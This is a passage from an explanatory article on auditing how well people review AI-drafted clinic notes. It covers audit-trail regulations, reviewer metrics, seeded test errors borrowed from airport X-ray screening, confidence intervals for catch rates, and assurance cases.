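Two sets of US rules show what regulators have long required of such logs. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), covers electronic records that FDA regulations require, such as those from drug manufacturing. An ordinary clinic note generally falls outside it, but many of its requirements would suit an approval gate:

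- The system must keep a secure audit trail, with the time of each entry, change and deletion, and changes must not hide earlier information.
- It must check that people have the authority to sign and, where appropriate, that steps happen in the permitted order.
- A signed record must include the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship.
- The signature must be linked to the record so that nobody can easily copy it to another one.

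Part 11 requires each signature to belong to one individual, so a shared service account can't be the signer. But it sets no minimum review time. Someone who signs several records in one session must enter both an identifier and a password for the first, but only one of the two for each of the rest. They could therefore sign 40 records in a few minutes, each with "review" as the signature's stated meaning.

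According to *21 CFR Part 11* (2026), a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA announced that for now it would not enforce Part 11's requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying. Part 11 remains in effect, and companies must still meet the underlying rules for drugs and devices.

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. It used to require them to keep electronic records in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase. Amendments that the SEC has applied since May 2023 also allow a system with a complete audit trail. According to the text on eCFR, the trail must show every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it, and must allow the firm to recreate the original record. A firm that uses the unerasable format must have an audit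 system that holds people accountable for what they enter and change.

A permanent record can contain a wrong entry, and unerasable storage would preserve a loan refusal whether or not anyone had approved it. Neither rule requires evidence that the signer examined the content.

### What approval rates, review times and edits can show

Most software already collects three measures of reviewers' behaviour. One is *edit distance*, the amount of text a reviewer changed, for example the number of words added, removed or replaced.

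| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change, or a reviewer who never rejects anything | Whether the approved drafts were correct |
| Review time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the draft | Whether the reviewer was reading while the draft was open |
| Edit distance | Drafts that someone worked on | Whether anyone checked the unedited drafts |

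A high approval rate is what an organisation should expect from a good AI. Wu and colleagues allow for this in an alarm that monitors how often ClinGuard's automatic checks accept the AI agent's proposals. It uses entropy, a measure of how varied a set of outcomes is:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of proposals that receive each verdict. If the checks approve 90% and send back 10% for revision, H is about 0.33 (with natural logarithms). If they approve everything, H is zero. The alarm goes off when H moves well away from that hospital unit's usual level, or when approvals reach 100% without a recent change of policy. A hospital could monitor its doctors' approvals in the same way, but an alarm would be a reason to investigate, not proof of carelessness. No one could tell from Claude Code's approval rate, for example, how few people would refuse a dangerous command.

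Review time is better for detecting skipped reviews than for confirming careful ones. Most people need over a minute to read a 300-word note, so a doctor who approves it after three seconds almost certainly didn't review it fully, unless they had already read it elsewhere. A doctor who approves it after three minutes could have been reading carefully or talking on the phone. If managers start to flag approvals that take under 60 seconds, some reviewers will leave drafts open just long enough to avoid being flagged.

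Edits have similar limits, since doctors rewrite correct text and leave good drafts alone. All three measures help the auditor decide which reviewers or types of draft to examine first. The auditor needs drafts whose errors are known to find the catch rate.

### Fake guns in airport X-rays

Airports have used seeded errors for decades because real weapons are too rare in baggage for airports to measure how well screeners find them. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of guns and other threats into X-rays of passengers' bags and records how screeners respond.

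Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to insert a fake threat into 2.9% of images. When a screener suspected something and pressed a button, the system immediately revealed whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener had to examine the same bag again without it, so that they still checked the bag properly for real weapons.

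The researchers first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. It took about 100 tests per screener to reach 0.7, a usual minimum for comparing groups. A standard formula predicts the effect of having k times as many tests:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

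If a score based on 100 tests has a reliability of 0.7, increasing the number of tests to 200 raises the reliability to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining.

The scores also predicted how well screeners found real prohibited items that testers tried to carry through security. In 1,184 of these covert tests, a screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fake ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real items get through. Similarly, a hospital should expect its doctors to catch a somewhat smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

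The gap may be partly because some fakes look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners 600 images containing fake threats. In about one image in six, the fake threat lay at an odd angle to the other objects, which made it easier to find. The overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without these flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the fakes instead of 11.7%.

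### Planting errors in text

An error planted in a clinic note to test the approval step might be a changed dose, an examination that never happened or a missing allergy. Researchers who plant errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers have already encountered several of the practical problems.

Some planted errors turn out not to be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a hand check of 40 planted errors, of which 33 were valid, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. A hospital that skipped this check would count a doctor's correct approval of a harmless change as a missed error. At least two clinicians should agree that each planted change is an error before anyone uses it.

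The wording of a planted error can also reveal it to the reviewer. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI model wrote contradictions into papers. Human raters examined 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A hospital can reduce this problem by reusing errors its own scribe has made, such as a plan recorded as completed.

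*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has a good overall design for the test. Each paper has one clean version and three versions with four errors each, graded from subtle to blatant. The clean version shows how often a reviewer objects to correct text, which is needed to calculate sensitivity. Including only a few errors per version keeps the papers realistic. A one-page clinic note would usually need just one error to stay realistic.

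Tests of the approval step should score omissions separately from other errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. A hospital that tests its doctors by planting only invented content in AI drafts could get a reassuring result without learning how often they miss omissions, which are probably the errors they miss most.

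In finance, Lijo planted errors in drafts: figures from the wrong period or company, year-to-date totals, swapped digits, and ratios with the wrong numerator. An AI reviewer caught none of them when it couldn't look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three, and 100% with nine. Planting errors like these tests whether a reviewer consulted the evidence, because they can't be detected from the draft alone.

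### From a test score to an error rate

Suppose a hospital plants 100 errors over several months and its doctors catch 62. The catch rate is 62%, but another 100 errors would give a slightly different result. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.62, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 52% to 71%. If 2% of real drafts are wrong, the formula for escaped errors gives:

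- at a catch rate of 71%, 2% × 0.29 = about 0.6% of entries
- at a catch rate of 52%, 2% × 0.48 = about 1.0% of entries.

Out of 10,000 notes, 200 drafts would be wrong, and roughly 60 to 100 of those errors would reach the chart.

The interval reflects only sampling error. It is valid only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which the airport results make doubtful, and if the 2% is exact. It is also too narrow if a few doctors account for most of the misses, because 100 errors spread over 20 doctors then provide less information than 100 independent tests.

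The same data are too sparse to rank the doctors, because each has had only five planted errors. If a doctor caught three of them, the 95% confidence interval for that doctor's catch rate runs from about 23% to 88%. A doctor who signs 100 notes a week, two of them with planted errors, would need almost a year to reach 100 tests.

### Keeping planted errors out of the record

A hospital that plants a false dose must make sure that no patient receives it. The safest design lets the doctor see the altered draft but makes it impossible to file:

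1. A testing service, separate from the AI, stores the real draft and makes an altered copy. It adds the copy's hash to a list that the commit adapter always rejects.
2. The doctor's screen displays the copy. The software hides it from other staff and programs, which might otherwise read it as an ordinary unsigned note.
3. The doctor approves, edits or rejects the copy, and the service logs whether she caught the error. Her click doesn't create an approval that could release a note.
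4. The screen immediately reveals the planted error and restores the original wording, along with any other changes she made. She then approves this version, and the adapter files it.

If she edits the copy in step 3, its hash no longer matches the list, so the missing approval is an essential second safeguard. If the software crashes before step 4, the real note remains a draft. The service should also search new entries for the planted wording, in case someone has copied it into another document.

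None of this helps if the doctor acts on the false text before learning it was a test, for instance by telling a nurse the wrong dose. Hospitals should therefore not alter urgent orders or drafts that staff use before the doctor signs them. They can test those in separate exercises with invented patients.

### Objections to planted errors

The most serious objection to planting errors is that the hospital deceives its own staff. The hospital can address this by telling staff that planted errors exist, how often they occur and what happens to the results, without revealing which drafts contain them. The airport screeners also knew about their tests. How the hospital uses the results matters as much as what it discloses. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but a doctor who expects punishment has a reason to hunt for planted errors instead of reading the note as a whole.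 Five tests also reveal little about one person, so a hospital has good reason to use the results only to improve the process.

The extra workload depends on how the test is designed. If it alters a draft the doctor has to read anyway, it adds only the time to reveal the error and have the doctor approve the draft again, perhaps a minute each time. An invented invoice or loan application takes as long to review as a real one. Preparing and checking the errors probably takes more work than either.

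Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests. At the European airport, average scores rose over the four years, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiar images. As scores bunched near the top, the number of tests per screener needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

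Regularly planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If 2% of drafts contain real errors and another 2% contain planted ones, reviewers find errors about twice as often and have more reason to look. Airports plant fake threats partly for this benefit. But the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue, so a hospital that tests for one month and stops shouldn't assume that its doctors remain as careful.

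### Reviewing approved entries again

A second method, *blind re-review*, looks for real errors. Another qualified person checks a random sample of approved entries against the evidence without knowing who approved them or what the first reviewer changed. For a clinic note, this person needs the recording or transcript, so the hospital has to choose the sample before the software deletes that source.

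Suppose a second doctor checks 300 signed notes and finds serious errors in three. The estimated share of signed notes with serious errors is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.9%. The second doctor will also miss some errors. If the hospital mixes in notes with planted errors and she catches 80% of the planted errors, the estimate rises to 1.25%.

The results of each method can be used to check the other. With 2% of drafts wrong, an escaped-error rate of 1.25% implies that the first reviewers caught only about 38% of real errors, compared with 62% of planted ones. A sample of 300 is far too small to establish this gap, which would suggest that the planted errors were too easy. The interval also includes 0.76%, the escaped-error rate expected if reviewers caught 62% of real errors. Distinguishing between the two rates would take thousands of notes. Testing with planted errors is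 more efficient because a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 ordinary drafts to find 100 real errors.

The auditor also needs blind review of unapproved drafts, because the 2% figure comes from them. The audit has to use the same unit, such as claims or reports, and the same definition of an error throughout. In the AI reports that Tang and Carson studied, two reviewers checked 240 claims and found 84% fully supported by their sources, yet 70% of the reports needed at least one correction.

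### An assurance case

Safety engineers often combine such results in an *assurance case*, a structured argument linking a safety claim to its evidence. They provide evidence for each part of the claim and state what could make that evidence misleading. Suppose a hospital claims that no AI-drafted note entered the chart without a doctor's approval in the past six months, and that at most 1% entered with a serious error.

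| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The gate blocks unapproved writes | It blocked 40 attempts and accepted five valid writes | Testers may not have thought of every route |
| Nothing went around the gate | Staff matched all 30,000 new notes to an approval or a typing session | Pasted AI text looks like a doctor's own |
| About 2% of drafts are wrong | Independent doctors found 20 wrong drafts in 1,000 | The interval is 1.3% to 3.1% |
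| Doctors catch about 62% of errors | They caught 62 of 100 planted errors | The interval is 52% to 71%, and real errors may be harder |

The first two rows support the claim about approval, except for pasted text, which the hospital should explicitly exclude. The last two rows don't support the 1% claim. Multiplying the two best estimates suggests that 0.76% of notes contain errors that doctors missed, but if 3.1% of drafts are wrong and doctors catch only 52% of the errors, about 1.5% of notes are wrong. The hospital can either claim 1.5% or collect more data. Without the table, it might have relied on the 0.76% and reported that it had met its target.

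An assurance case also goes out of date, because a new model may make different errors and a busier clinic may leave less time for review. Wu and colleagues propose resetting ClinGuard's baselines whenever the model, policies or workflow change, and using a running total of departures from normal to detect gradual shifts. If this method were applied to planted errors, the total would rise each time reviewers missed one and fall each time they caught one. A lasting decline in the catch rate would push the total over a set limit, while one bad week would barely affect it.

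### What organisations do in practice

Few organisations seem to test their reviewers in this way. Biro and colleagues, who include a contributor from the scribe company Suki, wrote in August 2026 that AI scribes have no standard evaluation process. Vendors can't see how a hospital works, so they often monitor their products through indirect figures such as how much clinicians use them. Few vendors provide systematic evidence on how clinicians detect errors in the drafts.

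Biro and colleagues recommend that hospitals run their own tests, including observation of clinicians at work, but concede that most US healthcare organisations may not be able to. Those without the staff will have to rely on vendors and on results from large academic hospitals, whose review screens and workloads may be quite different. The article is based on the group's experience and existing literature, not a survey, so it can't show how many hospitals already run such tests.

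Audit trails vary as well. No finished standard specifies what a hospital must store about an AI-drafted note, and HL7's draft labelling guide leaves provenance optional. Two hospitals using the same AI scribe could therefore keep different records, one with the original draft and every edit, the other with only a signature and a time. An outside auditor could calculate the edit distance between the draft and the signed note at the first hospital but not at the second, and so couldn't compare the two on that measure.

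More detailed systems are still some way from routine use. ClinGuard's designers have applied for a patent and plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals, in which units would switch from usual care to the new system at random times. The main outcomes would be how long it takes to place a patient in a nursing facility and how often staff have to redo work. The trial would also count the unsafe proposals the software intercepts, but the published plan doesn't include a count of the errors human approvers catch.
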